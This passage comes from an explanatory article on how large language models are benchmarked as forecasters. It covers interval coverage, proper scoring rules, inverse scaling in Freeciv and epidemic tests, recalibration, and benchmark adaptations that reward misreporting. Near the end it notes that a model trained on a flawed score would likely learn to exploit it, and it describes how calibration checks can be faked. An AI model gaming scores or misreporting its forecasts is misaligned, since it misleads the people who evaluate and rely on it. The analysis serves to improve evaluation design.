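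No model reached 90 percent coverage. The last column of the table shows how much wider the intervals would need to be to reach it if errors followed a bell curve.

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals | Extra width needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 31% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 42% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 65% |
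| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 85% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 89% |

With 1,000 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the table shows that all the models were overconfident but is only weak evidence that the second did better than the fifth. The models did far better than people usually do. Haran cites research in which people's 90 percent intervals contained the answer about half the time. But the questions were different, and the models could look things up.

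Qin and Andriushchenko also applied the interval score to the logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes. An interval from 50 to 200 adds a penalty of 1.4 for its width, and an outcome outside it by a factor of two adds another 13.9. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.32. If its intervals had never missed, their upper ends would typically have been about 1,500 times their lower ends, so misses must account for most of the score. Very large misses can dominate it. Answering in thousands when the question asks for units would add a penalty of about 138, so ten such mistakes would add 1.4 to a model's average. Wide intervals don't guarantee good coverage. Sonnet 4.5's were fairly wide and still missed 32 percent of the answers.

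When the answer was between 1 and 10, most models' intervals contained it more than 80 percent of the time. When it was above 100,000, the rate fell below 65 percent for most models and below 50 percent for several. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models struggle with scale. That is plausible, but sorting questions by their answers exaggerates the effect. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's intervals would miss more often on the questions with the largest answers, because those answers are more likely to have been surprisingly high. Sorting by the model's own median forecast would avoid this.

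Qin and Andriushchenko varied how much four models reasoned before answering, giving them background information but no search tool. The table gives coverage, with the log interval score in brackets (lower scores are better).

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% (7.43) | 78.4% (6.97) | 76.0% (7.42) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% (7.45) | 69.7% (7.05) | 72.5% (6.74) |
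| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% (8.35) | 71.3% (8.12) | 72.7% (7.80) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% (8.62) | not available | 65.0% (8.29) |

Opus 4.5 gained the most, 7 points. The other changes are small enough that chance could explain them, although three of the four models improved with every step. GPT-5.1's coverage was lower with the search tool (74.6 percent) than at any effort level without it. Access to news doesn't seem to be what limits the strongest models' calibration.

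**Target level.** Three models also gave 80 and 95 percent intervals. They widened their intervals when asked for more confidence, but by too little, and the shortfall was largest at 95 percent. For GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5, the log interval score improved at higher targets. This makes sense if the penalty for a miss was the same at all three levels, because an overconfident model's 95 percent interval is then closer to a good 90 percent interval than its narrower ones are. If the penalty rose with the target, as the definition of the interval score requires, an improvement would be surprising, because even a perfect forecaster's expected score worsens at higher targets. For a normally distributed outcome, it goes from 3.5 standard deviations for an 80 percent interval to 4.7 for a 95 percent one.

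### Were the answers already known?

A benchmark of this kind measures forecasting only if the answers weren't available when the models made their predictions. Qin and Andriushchenko say they filtered out questions that a model could answer by recalling facts, but the three sample questions they print don't pass that test.

| Question | Answer | When the figure became public |
|---|---|---|
| Annual climate finance that developed countries agreed to provide by 2035, in billions of dollars | 300 | November 2024, at the UN climate conference in Baku |
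| Confirmed deaths in the Air India crash at Ahmedabad, by October 2025 | 260 | Within weeks of the crash in June 2025 |
| Silver supply deficit in 2025, in million ounces | 117.6 | April 2025, as an industry forecast |

A model with a good archive search could probably have found all three figures. The silver question is the strangest, because its answer matches a forecast published in the spring rather than a measurement of the whole year.

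Three examples are little evidence about the other 997 questions, but they make the coverage figures harder to interpret. If many answers were in the archive, a model that found them would give very narrow intervals and be right nearly every time, so its coverage on the questions it actually had to forecast would be worse than its average. Some misses may also have come from failed searches rather than misjudged uncertainty. Coverage fell from about 86 percent when a model searched once to 65 percent when it searched five times, presumably because models searched longest when the answer was hard to find. Checking each question against the archive and reporting coverage separately for those whose answers were already there could resolve the ambiguity.

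### The same model, asked differently

The best evidence on format effects comes from studies that change the request while keeping the model and questions fixed. In one such test, Qin and Andriushchenko asked for an interval without stating a level, instead of asking for a 90 percent interval.

| Model | Coverage with 90% stated | Coverage with no level stated | Log interval score with 90% stated | Log interval score with no level stated |
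|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 68.2% | 7.32 | 11.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 67.0% | 7.00 | 10.71 |

Changing one phrase in the prompt moved coverage by about 7 points, more than the gap between the second and fifth models in the table above. But the lower figures don't necessarily show worse calibration. A model given no target can reasonably give a 70 percent range, and 68 percent coverage would then be nearly perfect. When GPT-5.1 forecast Montreal's population in 2027, for example, it volunteered a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million with no probability attached. The interval score for a 90 percent interval penalizes such a range as if it were meant to have a 90 percent chance of containing the answer.

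A confidence number can be ambiguous when it accompanies a yes-or-no answer. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 yes-or-no questions. Each model had to answer yes or no and add a confidence between 0 and 1, which the researchers scored as the probability of yes. One example answer was "no" with a confidence of 0.34, which fits that reading. Another was "no" with 0.85, which they describe as high confidence in no. If the model meant a 15 percent chance of yes and the event didn't happen, its squared error should be 0.02, but the researchers' scoring rule gives 0.72.

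On 25 geopolitical questions, GPT-4.1 gave the right answer 88 percent of the time but had a Brier score of 0.40, while GPT-5, with 84 percent accuracy, scored 0.14. GPT-4.1's averages show that some of its confidences were on the opposite side of one half from its answers. If none had been, each right answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so its Brier score couldn't have exceeded 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. Its high score may therefore reflect a different interpretation of the confidence field rather than poor calibration. Asking for "the probability that the answer is yes" would have removed the ambiguity.

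None of these studies repeats the full human experiment by having a model produce intervals and then, in a fresh conversation, judge the probability of the same intervals. That test would be easy to run and would show whether models' narrow ranges match the probabilities they assign to the same events in another format.

### Other ways to get a distribution

An organiser who doesn't trust stated intervals can derive a distribution in other ways, the simplest of which is to ask the same question many times and treat the answers as a sample. If a bot draws n answers and uses the lowest and highest as its range, a further answer from the same model falls inside with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). This probability is 67 percent for five answers and reaches 90 percent only with nineteen. Another problem is that the spread of the answers measures how much the model's output varies, which needn't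 match how uncertain the outcome is. For example, a model that always gives the same best guess has no spread even when the outcome is uncertain.

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, avoid repeated sampling by training a probe, a small network that takes a language model's internal activations as input. They gave Llama-2-7B, an older open model, a series of numbers to continue. From the activations after the last number, the probe predicted seven percentiles of the answers the model would have produced. They trained the probe to minimize the quantile loss on 100 sampled answers per series. Because the numbers varied widely in size, the probe predicted the order of magnitude first and the scaled value second.

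The probe's 90 percent intervals contained between 90.5 and 91.3 percent of the model's sampled answers on artificial data. On real series, coverage was 88.5 percent when the probe was trained on other series from the same collections, 82.1 percent on collections not used in training, and 67.7 percent when it was trained only on artificial data. These figures measure agreement with the model's own answers rather than with actual outcomes, so if the model is overconfident, an accurate probe will be too. In a separate test against the actual next value, a probe that predicted the mean did about as well as the average of 20 to 25 sampled answers. The method therefore saves computing time, but it requires access to the model's internals and a new probe for each model.

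*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes the final forecast with a fixed formula instead of asking the language model for it. The system starts with a prior, the probability of each outcome before it considers any evidence. The model then reads each piece of evidence separately and rates how strongly it supports each outcome. The formula multiplies these ratings, called likelihoods, by the prior and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two outcomes start equally likely and one report favours the first by 0.85 to 0.15, the formula gives the first outcome a probability of 85 percent. Three independent reports of the same strength give 99.5 percent.

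If one report supports a forecast of 85 percent, three news stories that copy it should not raise the forecast, so LEAP groups evidence by source and keeps one item per group. On 60 test tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the average gap between the model's confidence in its top answer and its accuracy was 0.184 when the model read everything and forecast directly. With the same evidence, the gap was 0.088 with LEAP, 0.158 with LEAP but no grouping, and 0.213 with LEAP but no prior, which is worse than forecasting directly. Some of LEAP's advantage could have come from its extra computation, but a direct forecaster with the same prior and a similar amount of computation still had a gap of 0.147.

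This is the cleanest recent demonstration that the step from evidence to forecast changes calibration, though 60 tasks are few for measuring such gaps. The evidence is weaker for numerical forecasts, which make up only 52 of the full benchmark's 347 tasks. More than half of the tasks are converted research questions instead of forecasts. For numbers, the researchers divided the CRPS by the size of the actual answer, which rewards low forecasts, and capped the result at 1, so larger errors beyond the cap don't worsen the score.

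LEAP's own worked example shows that a wider, more cautious forecast can score worse than a narrower one. The forecasts were for the highest price of Apple's shares on 23 January 2026, which turned out to be $249.41. The direct forecast was an 80 percent interval from $245.50 to $253.50. LEAP produced a bell curve centred on $250.16, whose 80 percent interval runs from about $242.80 to $257.50. Because both intervals contain the answer, the interval score is the width of each, and lower is better. The direct forecast scored 8.0 and LEAP 14.6. A single case proves nothing about calibration.

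### From a few percentiles to a curve

Many bots give a few percentiles, which a program must turn into a full curve if the organiser uses the log score or the CRPS. How the program does this can affect the score as much as the forecast does.

Suppose the possible answers run from 0 to 200 and a bot gives 80, 100 and 120 as its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Two programs can turn these percentiles into different distributions that both match them exactly. One joins the cumulative probabilities with straight lines, which spreads the top 10 percent of the probability evenly between 120 and 200. The other fits a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15.6.

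| Outcome | Log score, straight lines | Log score, bell curve | CRPS, straight lines | CRPS, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.91 | −3.67 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 130 | −6.68 | −5.51 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| 150 | −6.68 | −8.80 | 37.8 | 41.2 |

Higher log scores and lower CRPS values are better. The straight-line version gives the outcome of 150 about eight times the density that the bell curve does, although the bot's forecast didn't specify how its last 10 percent was distributed. The resulting gap of 2.1 in the log score is as large as the gap between forecasting 80 percent and 10 percent for an event that happens. The CRPS changes by about a tenth.

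The quantile loss and the interval score use only the numbers that the bot stated, so they don't depend on the curve. They are the safer choice when an organiser collects just a few percentiles. If a contest requires a full curve, bot makers can reduce the guesswork by asking the model for more percentiles, especially in the tails. Some successful entrants in Metaculus's tournaments replaced straight lines with smooth curves that never turn downwards, and one reported better results after asking the model for a mean and a standard deviation. That last method also assumes the shape of the tails, but the assumption is explicit.

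### Answers that a program can't use

A bot's forecast can also fail before anyone scores it. Metaculus reports that one bot maker lost roughly $500 in prize money because of a bug on a rare question format. Another lost 80 points on one question by confusing units and about 150 points by missing ten questions. Such mistakes are more likely for distributions than for a single probability. Percentiles can come out in the wrong order, a model can write "4.1 million" where the program expects a plain number, and a program that takes logarithms can't handle a lower bound of zero, even though zero may be a reasonable bound for a count.

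How an organiser treats unusable answers can change the ranking of models. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions with an average Brier score of 0.15, and the scoring program can't read its answers to the other ten. The model scores 0.15 if the organiser drops those ten, 0.16 if they are replaced with 50 percent, and 0.235 if they are counted as completely wrong. Dropping them also rewards a model whose output tends to be unreadable on hard questions.

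Published results sometimes show signs of this problem. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues applied LEAP to evidence from an agent system called DeerFlow, the direct forecasts had an average normalised CRPS of 1.0000, the maximum. Every numerical forecast must have hit the cap, which suggests missing or unreadable distributions more than poor judgment. In QuantSightBench, GPT-5.4's coverage of 75.33 percent can't be a share of exactly 1,000 answers, so the number of answers was probably different, unless the figure is an average over several runs. Benchmark papers could settle such questions by reporting the number of unusable answers for each model and format.

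### Recalibration and capping

If a bot repeatedly makes the same kind of error, its maker can correct its forecasts afterward. The usual method for probabilities is Platt scaling, which converts a probability into the logarithm of its odds, multiplies that by one constant, adds another and converts the result back. With nothing added, a multiplier of one half turns a forecast of 90 percent (odds of 9 to 1) into 75 percent (odds of 3 to 1). A multiplier above 1 corrects forecasts that are too close to 50 percent by moving them toward 0 or 100 percent. The maker chooses the constants that would have given the best score on earlier questions.

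Metaculus tested this on bots' forecasts from two quarterly tournaments. The average Brier score improved by small but statistically significant amounts, 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The smaller gain on multiple-choice questions doesn't necessarily mean that bots need less correction there, because the scale of the Brier score depends on the number of options and on how the organiser averages over them.

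The simplest way to correct intervals is to multiply the widths of new ones by the factor at which 90 percent of past intervals would have contained the answer. Conformal prediction, a related technique, uses past errors to build intervals with guaranteed average coverage, provided that new questions resemble old ones. Neither technique identifies which intervals were too narrow. If a model misses a quarter of outcomes because it gets the units wrong a few times and is slightly overconfident elsewhere, correction would make its intervals needlessly wide on most questions. Good coverage after correction is therefore weak evidence of skill, and a forecaster can fake good coverage.

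Statistical correction may work better for bots than for people, because a bot can answer thousands of questions under identical conditions. According to the psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in the statistics blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), research on people has found no mathematical fix that works consistently, though some psychological techniques might help a lot.

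Many bot makers also cap their forecasts, for example by lowering anything above 97 percent to 97. In Metaculus's survey of entrants from autumn 2025, 47 percent of the fifteen highest-ranked winners who responded did so, compared with 29 percent of the lower-ranked half. This doesn't prove that capping improved their rankings, since better bot makers may be more careful in general, but there is a good mathematical reason to expect it to help.

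Suppose a bot forecasts 99.9 percent. Capping the forecast at 97 percent worsens the log score by 0.03 if the event happens and improves it by 3.4 if it doesn't. The forecast implies an error rate of 1 in 1,000, but the cap improves the average score if more than about 1 in 117 of these forecasts is wrong. A bot can easily exceed that rate by misreading a question, relying on an old news story or assuming that an open question has already resolved. Under the Brier score, the largest possible loss is 1, so capping helps only if more than about 1 in 65 is wrong.

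A numerical forecast needs a different kind of cap, because the bot may give the true answer a density close to zero. The maker can blend the bot's curve with a flat distribution over all possible answers, for example with 95 percent of the weight on the bot's curve and 5 percent on the flat one. The blend's log score is then never more than about 0.05 below that of the original curve, or more than 3.0 below that of a flat forecast.

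## When the choice of score reverses which model looks better

Unlike changing the request, changing the score doesn't change the forecast, but it can reverse which model looks better. In May 2026, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute reported that more capable models did better under the Brier score and worse under the CRPS, even when both scores were calculated from the same forecasts. When more capable models do worse, researchers call the pattern "inverse scaling".

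### A strategy game as a test

The evidence comes mainly from a benchmark described in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) and set in Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Computer players run five civilizations that found cities, develop technologies and fight each other. A program pauses the game at turn 60 and writes a report on each civilization's treasury, population, territory and history. The models read the report and forecast the state of the game at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. The program then plays the game to the end, so the answers are available at once and no model can have seen them in training. The models made almost no mistakes on questions about facts stated in the report, so misreading it explains little of their forecasting error.

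Many questions come in pairs, such as how many cities the Komi civilization will have at turn 240 and whether it will have more than 25. For numerical questions, the model gives the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of its forecast.

In the May study, the same three researchers compared 28 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. They ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many public benchmarks into one number. The table gives the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, which ranges from 1, when the more capable of any two models is always more accurate, to −1, when it is always less accurate.

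| Score | Forecasts | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | Numerical questions on six quantities, at turn 270 | −0.42 |
| Brier score | Paired yes-or-no questions | +0.45 |
| CRPS | Numerical questions on the four quantities that often fall | −0.51 |
| Brier score | Yes-or-no forecasts derived from the same percentiles | +0.50 |

The last two rows are the most informative because they are based on the same model outputs. The researchers used each set of percentiles to calculate the probability that the quantity would exceed the median outcome for questions of that type.

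The four quantities that often fall are treasury, territory, population and number of cities. Treasuries dropped by more than 40 percent from their peak in 91 percent of cases, and each of the other three declined in 35 to 48 percent of cases. At turn 270, the correlation was negative for all four. It was positive for the overall score and for the number of technologies, which can't fall. Only the treasury correlation (−0.46) was statistically significant on its own.

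### Better on the threshold, worse on the distribution

Suppose a civilization has 400 gold and its treasury's growth has been accelerating. Model A forecasts moderate growth, while Model B forecasts that the acceleration will continue. In six of ten such games, growth continues and the treasury reaches 1,500. In the other four, growth stops and the treasury falls to 300. The yes-or-no question is whether the treasury will exceed 800. The table approximates the CRPS as twice the average quantile loss over the five percentiles.

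| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentiles | 200, 400, 600, 800, 1,000 | 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 8,000 |
| Probability of more than 800 | 25% | 60% |
| CRPS if growth continues (lower is better) | 732 | 562 |
| CRPS if growth breaks (lower is better) | 172 | 682 |
| Average CRPS over the ten games | 508 | 610 |
| Average Brier score over the ten games | 0.363 | 0.240 |

Model B correctly gives continued growth a high probability, so it has the better Brier score. Its CRPS is worse because its 90th percentile is far above anything that happens. If that percentile had been 5,000 instead of 8,000, Model B's average CRPS would have been 490, better than Model A's. Its Brier score would have been the same, because the score for the yes-or-no question depends only on how much probability lies above 800, not on how far above.

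Lee and colleagues found that more capable models stated higher upper percentiles, while their 10th percentiles were placed no better or worse than those of weaker models. The higher upper percentiles were partly an improvement. At turn 270, only 61 percent of outcomes for the four quantities fell below the models' 90th percentiles, when 90 percent should have, and more capable models came closer to the right share. But when growth breaks, the CRPS penalizes more capable models for how far they overshoot. The models' low estimates were also too high when growth broke, and about half of the treasury outcomes at the last two points fell below their 10th percentiles.

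### Epidemics, straight lines and two sizes of Llama

To isolate the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics in populations of 100,000 to one million. At some point between day 70 and day 149, an intervention cut transmission by 30 to 70 percent. The models saw 60 days of rising numbers, without being told what the numbers measured, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models tended to be less accurate under the CRPS, with a correlation of −0.57 between capability and accuracy.

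It was positive on control series that rose in a straight line, at 0.52 when the series dropped and then recovered and 0.70 when the drop was permanent. One appendix describes the control result as null, but that wouldn't be a reversal either. A drop alone therefore doesn't produce inverse scaling. The researchers conclude that the trigger is accelerating growth that then breaks. They did not test accelerating growth without a break, and an epidemic in a fixed population can't provide that test, because infections slow once few people are left to infect.

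The errors can be so large because the forecast horizon is long. A number that doubles every week grows about a billionfold in 210 days. A model that detects exponential growth and extrapolates it that far will forecast more infections than there are people.

A second experiment compared Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each size has a base version and a version that Meta trained further to be an assistant. The researchers had each model continue the series ten times and scored the ten continuations as a sample, instead of asking for percentiles. The table gives the median CRPS at 210 days over 100 series of each kind.

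| Model | Simulated epidemics (lower is better) | Straight-line series (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, assistant | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, base | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, assistant | 23,000 | 5.4 |

Larger model size and further training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the combination was worst by far. At 16 days ahead, though, further training made little difference. The averages are much more extreme than the medians. Even without the top and bottom 10 percent of series, the larger assistant model's average error was 3.6 × 10¹⁶, although no simulated population exceeded a million. Capping every forecast at one million would have removed almost all of that error, so the experiment partly measures a failure to apply an obvious limit.

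### Real data

The largest real data set has 1,339 state-seasons of weekly measles counts from American states between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine. The correlation was −0.40 at 16 weeks ahead and −0.41 at 20 weeks. The researchers also report inverse scaling for COVID-19 (−0.49), house prices and hyperinflation, though the house price data cover only 19 cities and the hyperinflation data only 12 episodes. A test on influenza showed no reversal, so the pattern doesn't hold for every epidemic disease.

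Telling the models what the numbers measured removed the reversal for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation. When asked directly what was happening to a country's economy during the period, four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases.

For measles, the researchers calculated Brier scores at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the actual outcomes. At 16 weeks, more capable models did better at all nine, but they did worse on the CRPS, which is the Brier score added up over every threshold. The reversal must therefore come mostly from thresholds higher than nearly all the outcomes, where some models put probability on numbers that never occurred.

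This doesn't quite match the researchers' explanation that capable models are penalized for a high 90th percentile the many times the outcome stays near the middle of the forecast. In the measles data, 79 percent of outcomes at 16 weeks were above the 90th percentile, so most forecasts were too low. A minority of forecasts that were far too high is a better explanation. Several models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, more than a single state would plausibly report in a week, while the three Mistral models averaged between about 390 and 420.

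### How well the result holds up

The raw CRPS gives most weight to the quantities with the largest numbers, which in the game are treasuries. Without them, the correlation at turn 270 shrinks to −0.26 and is no longer significant (p = 0.18), although at turn 240 it is still −0.42. Dividing the CRPS by the typical size of each quantity barely changes the result for the four quantities that often fall (−0.49). Taking logarithms of forecasts and outcomes would also reduce the influence of a single huge overshoot among questions of the same type, which that division doesn't do. In the treasury example, Model B would then beat Model A (0.51 against 0.59, where lower is better), despite Model B's 90th percentile of 8,000.

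So which model looks better may depend on the scale as well as on the score. The ordinary scale is harder to justify for gold in a game than for an epidemic, as it also is for benchmarks that mix share prices and protest counts.

With only five percentiles, the shape of the tails also depends on interpolation. The Llama experiment used sampled continuations and showed the same failure. This partly addresses the objection, but the experiment covered only four models.

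Many of the models did little or no reasoning before they answered. In the game, 11 of the 28 reasoned by default, 6 could reason but didn't, and 11 couldn't. Among the 11 that reasoned, the correlation was stronger than in the whole group (−0.56, p = 0.073). In the epidemic and measles tests, nearly all models ran at their lowest reasoning setting. The researchers repeated part of the measles test with three strong models reasoning at length. The models' scores improved at some middle horizons but hardly changed at 16 and 20 weeks.

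Related models tend to behave alike, so the 28 models don't amount to 28 independent observations. When the researchers kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release families, the game correlation strengthened to −0.68. The measles correlation is more fragile, weakening to −0.20 (p = 0.34) without the three Mistral models, two of which are the same model under different names.

The number of games is a greater concern. The study counts 55 worlds, but the June paper lists 11, so the 55 are probably the five civilizations in each of 11 games. Civilizations in the same game share its wars and alliances. The confidence intervals account for the choice of models but not the choice of games, so they can't show whether another 11 games would give the same result.

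The researchers acknowledge that they chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because growth had already broken down, so these cases can show that the failure occurs but not how often. The measles data were meant to avoid this problem by including mild seasons as well as severe ones. But the group's later paper describes the measles task as selecting sufficiently large outbreaks and using the complete season to place every forecast before the peak, whose timing real forecasters wouldn't know.

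### Newer models

In November 2026, Lee, Merrill and colleagues published a second paper, *ForecastBench-Sim*, which tested 24 models, including Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. This time more capable models had better CRPS in all three simulators. The correlation between capability and performance was 0.82 in a city-building game, 0.75 in an epidemic model and 0.59 in Freeciv, where it was positive at every horizon.

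The paper doesn't cite the May study, and the Freeciv tests differ in ways that could explain the change of sign.

| | May study | November paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 11, each continued once | 8, each continued 1,000 times |
| Longest horizon | 210 turns | 150 turns |
| Numerical questions about quantities that can fall | Four of the six types | 60 of 300 questions |
| Treasury questions | Yes | No |
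| Correlation between capability and accuracy (CRPS) | −0.42 at the longest horizon | +0.59 overall |

Most of the November questions are about counts that can only grow, such as technologies discovered or cities captured. The May study also found a positive correlation for technologies. So the November result shows that inverse scaling doesn't happen in every case, but the questions don't cover the quantities where the reversal was strongest.

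The epidemic simulator is a closer test because growth there does slow down. But the models received the disease's parameters and the population size of 5,000, and they forecast at most 40 days ahead. Capable models did better under those conditions, which fits the idea that the worst errors in May came from extending unlabelled numbers without any limit.

In Freeciv, even the best model did worse than a baseline that added the average change in the other games to the current value. The baseline's normalised CRPS, measured as the excess over a perfect forecast, was 0.070, and the best model's was 0.402. The models' upper percentiles were also still too low. At the longest horizon, outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile 56 percent of the time; the figure should have been at most 25 percent.

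The choice of questions can also reverse a ranking. Lee and colleagues estimated each Freeciv event's true probability from the 1,000 continuations, so they could score rare events separately from the rest. The two rankings of models were strongly negatively correlated (−0.70). Claude Sonnet 5 came first of 24 on rare events and 22nd on the others. Models that gave low probabilities to everything did well on rare events and badly on the rest.

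### Two crowd forecasts that changed places

The choice of score can change which human forecast looks better, too. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts in two ways. The Community Prediction is a median that takes account of when users made their forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with good records, then makes the result more extreme to correct for people's tendency to be too cautious. Metaculus compared the two on questions about artificial intelligence.

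| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions (lower is better) | CRPS, 88 numerical questions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed forecast | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The more elaborate method did better on yes-or-no questions and slightly worse on numerical ones. The two sets contain different questions, so this is a difference between question formats, not a case of two scores ranking the methods differently on the same forecasts.

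The Community Prediction was ahead of the Metaculus Prediction on both the CRPS and the log score, but its lead was much clearer under the log score, at 0.969 to 0.842. A reader of the analysis thought that the two had also changed places between these scores, but higher log scores are better. Staff explained that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst numerical questions and that making the forecasts more extreme made this worse. The log score penalizes such overconfidence more harshly than the CRPS does.

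### When proper scores must agree

If one of two forecasters reports the true probabilities, she will have the better average under any strictly proper score, given enough questions. Under a score that is proper but not strictly proper, the two may do equally well.

Proper scores also agree if both forecasters are calibrated and one knows everything the other knows and more. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) notes that agreement is guaranteed only in such cases. When two calibrated forecasters know different things, their ranking can depend on the score. Suppose it rains on half of all days. On one day in five, Grace knows for certain whether it will rain, and on the others she says 50 percent. Hugo says either 25 or 75 percent every day and is also calibrated. Hugo has the better average Brier score (0.188 against 0.200), and Grace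 has the better log score (−0.555 against −0.562).

The 28 models were not even calibrated, so nothing guaranteed that the Brier score and the CRPS would agree about them.

*Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) says one method dominates another if it beats it under every score suited to the quantity, which is a stricter standard than winning on one score. An organiser can check for dominance by scoring forecasts at many thresholds, including some far above the usual range. If neither method dominates, users should choose based on how harmful each kind of error would be to them, if they know, as *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) suggests. Someone who only needs to know whether the treasury will exceed 800 should choose Model B. But someone who used Model B's 90th percentile to decide how much storage to build would make room for 8,000 gold and never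 fill a fifth of it.

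## How benchmark adaptations make a proper score reward misreporting

Proper scores can disagree about two flawed forecasters, but none of them gives a forecaster a reason to misreport. Organisers often lose that guarantee without noticing, by dividing a score by the size of the answer, capping it, or calculating it only for questions that turned out to be interesting. One can check for this by working out which report has the best expected score given a forecaster's beliefs, and whether it matches those beliefs.

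This matters for bots too, even if nobody designs them to cheat. Developers can use proper scores to train forecasting models as well as evaluate them, as *AlphaBet* (2026) explains. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of a model trained on different scores. On 965 questions kept out of training, the version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the version trained on the log score had the best log score. A model trained on a flawed score would probably learn to exploit the flaw.

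### Coverage and percentile histograms

If an organiser asks for 90 percent intervals and ranks forecasters by how close their coverage is to 90 percent, a forecaster can get exactly 90 percent without knowing anything about the questions. On nine questions out of ten, she answers "minus infinity to infinity". On the tenth, she gives an interval that can't contain the answer, such as between −2 and −1 deaths. The interval score removes this incentive because it penalises width as well as misses.

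A more detailed check uses the whole distribution. For each question, the organiser finds the percentile of the forecast at which the outcome fell. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each tenth of the percentile range, so a histogram of these percentiles should be flat. Weather services use a version called the rank histogram, which counts how many of a model's runs fell below the actual value.

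A forecaster can fake this too. If she puts 5 percent of her probability far below any possible answer and 95 percent far above, the outcome is certain to fall at her 5th percentile. If she puts 15 percent below on the next question, then 25 and so on up to 95, her histogram has ten equal bars.

Honest forecasters can also get a flat histogram by accident, as Hamill warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001). Gneiting and colleagues included a forecaster based on Hamill's example in their simulated weather. He hands each day's forecast to one of three students, chosen at random. One always forecasts half a unit too high, another half a unit too low, and the third centres his forecasts correctly but makes them 30 percent too wide. Outcomes fall too often at the ends of the first two students' forecasts and too often in the middle of the third's, so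 the errors almost cancel. No bar of the combined histogram is visibly wrong, and the 90 percent intervals contain 89.5 percent of outcomes. His scores are still worse than the ideal forecaster's, with an average CRPS of 0.61 against 0.56 and a log score of −1.52 against −1.41.

Exaggeration can go undetected in the same way. In that simulated weather, a forecaster who multiplies every signal by 1.5 and widens her curves by 12 percent to match her larger errors gets a perfectly flat histogram. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, show that such a mismatch can also pass the other standard check, which compares the average spread of a model's runs with the average error of their mean. They report that forecasting centres often rely on that check alone when they adjust their models, and that such adjustments can improve the result of the check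 while making forecasts worse.

Drawing separate histograms for high and low forecasts would expose the exaggerating forecaster, because her outcomes would fall too often at the low end when she forecast a high value. But flat histograms only show that one kind of error is absent, so forecasters should still be ranked by a proper score.

### Weights that depend on the outcome

Suppose the answer to a question will be 1 or 10, with equal chances, and the organiser divides the CRPS by the answer so that large numbers don't dominate the average. A forecaster who gives 1 a probability of p has a CRPS of 9(1 − p)² if the answer is 1 and 9p² if it is 10. After the division, her expected score is

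½ · 9(1 − p)² + ½ · 0.9p²

Lower scores are better, and the forecaster's expected score is lowest when she reports a probability of 10/11, or about 91 percent, for the lower number. That report has an expected score of 0.41, compared with 1.24 for her honest report of 50 percent.

The same thing happens with any proper score S and any weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y. If the forecaster gives outcome y the probability g(y) and reports the distribution F, her expected score is the sum of g(y) · w(y) · S(F, y) over all outcomes. Let W be the sum of g(y) · w(y), and define a new distribution

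f(y) = g(y) · w(y) / W

Her expected score is then W times the expected score of someone who believes f. She can't change W, and S is proper, so her best report is f. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved this in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* and proposed alternatives that stay proper. In the example, the weights are 1 and 1/10, which turn equal chances into odds of 10 to 1.

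The rule also explains why percentage error favoured the pessimist in the first section. Absolute error rewards reporting the median. Dividing it by the outcome gives small outcomes more weight, so percentage error rewards reporting the median of this tilted distribution. For the volatile asset in Gneiting's simulation, the tilt towards zero is so strong that the best report is the smallest positive number allowed. A forecast of 0.0000000001 every day had an average error of 1.00, or 100 percent, while the statistician who submitted the true means had an average error of about 258,000.

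Dividing by the forecast instead causes the opposite problem, because a forecaster can shrink her penalties by forecasting high. An optimist who always said 5 beat the statistician, with a penalty of 0.87 against 0.97, although the true mean was usually much lower. The best report was 2.37 times the true mean.

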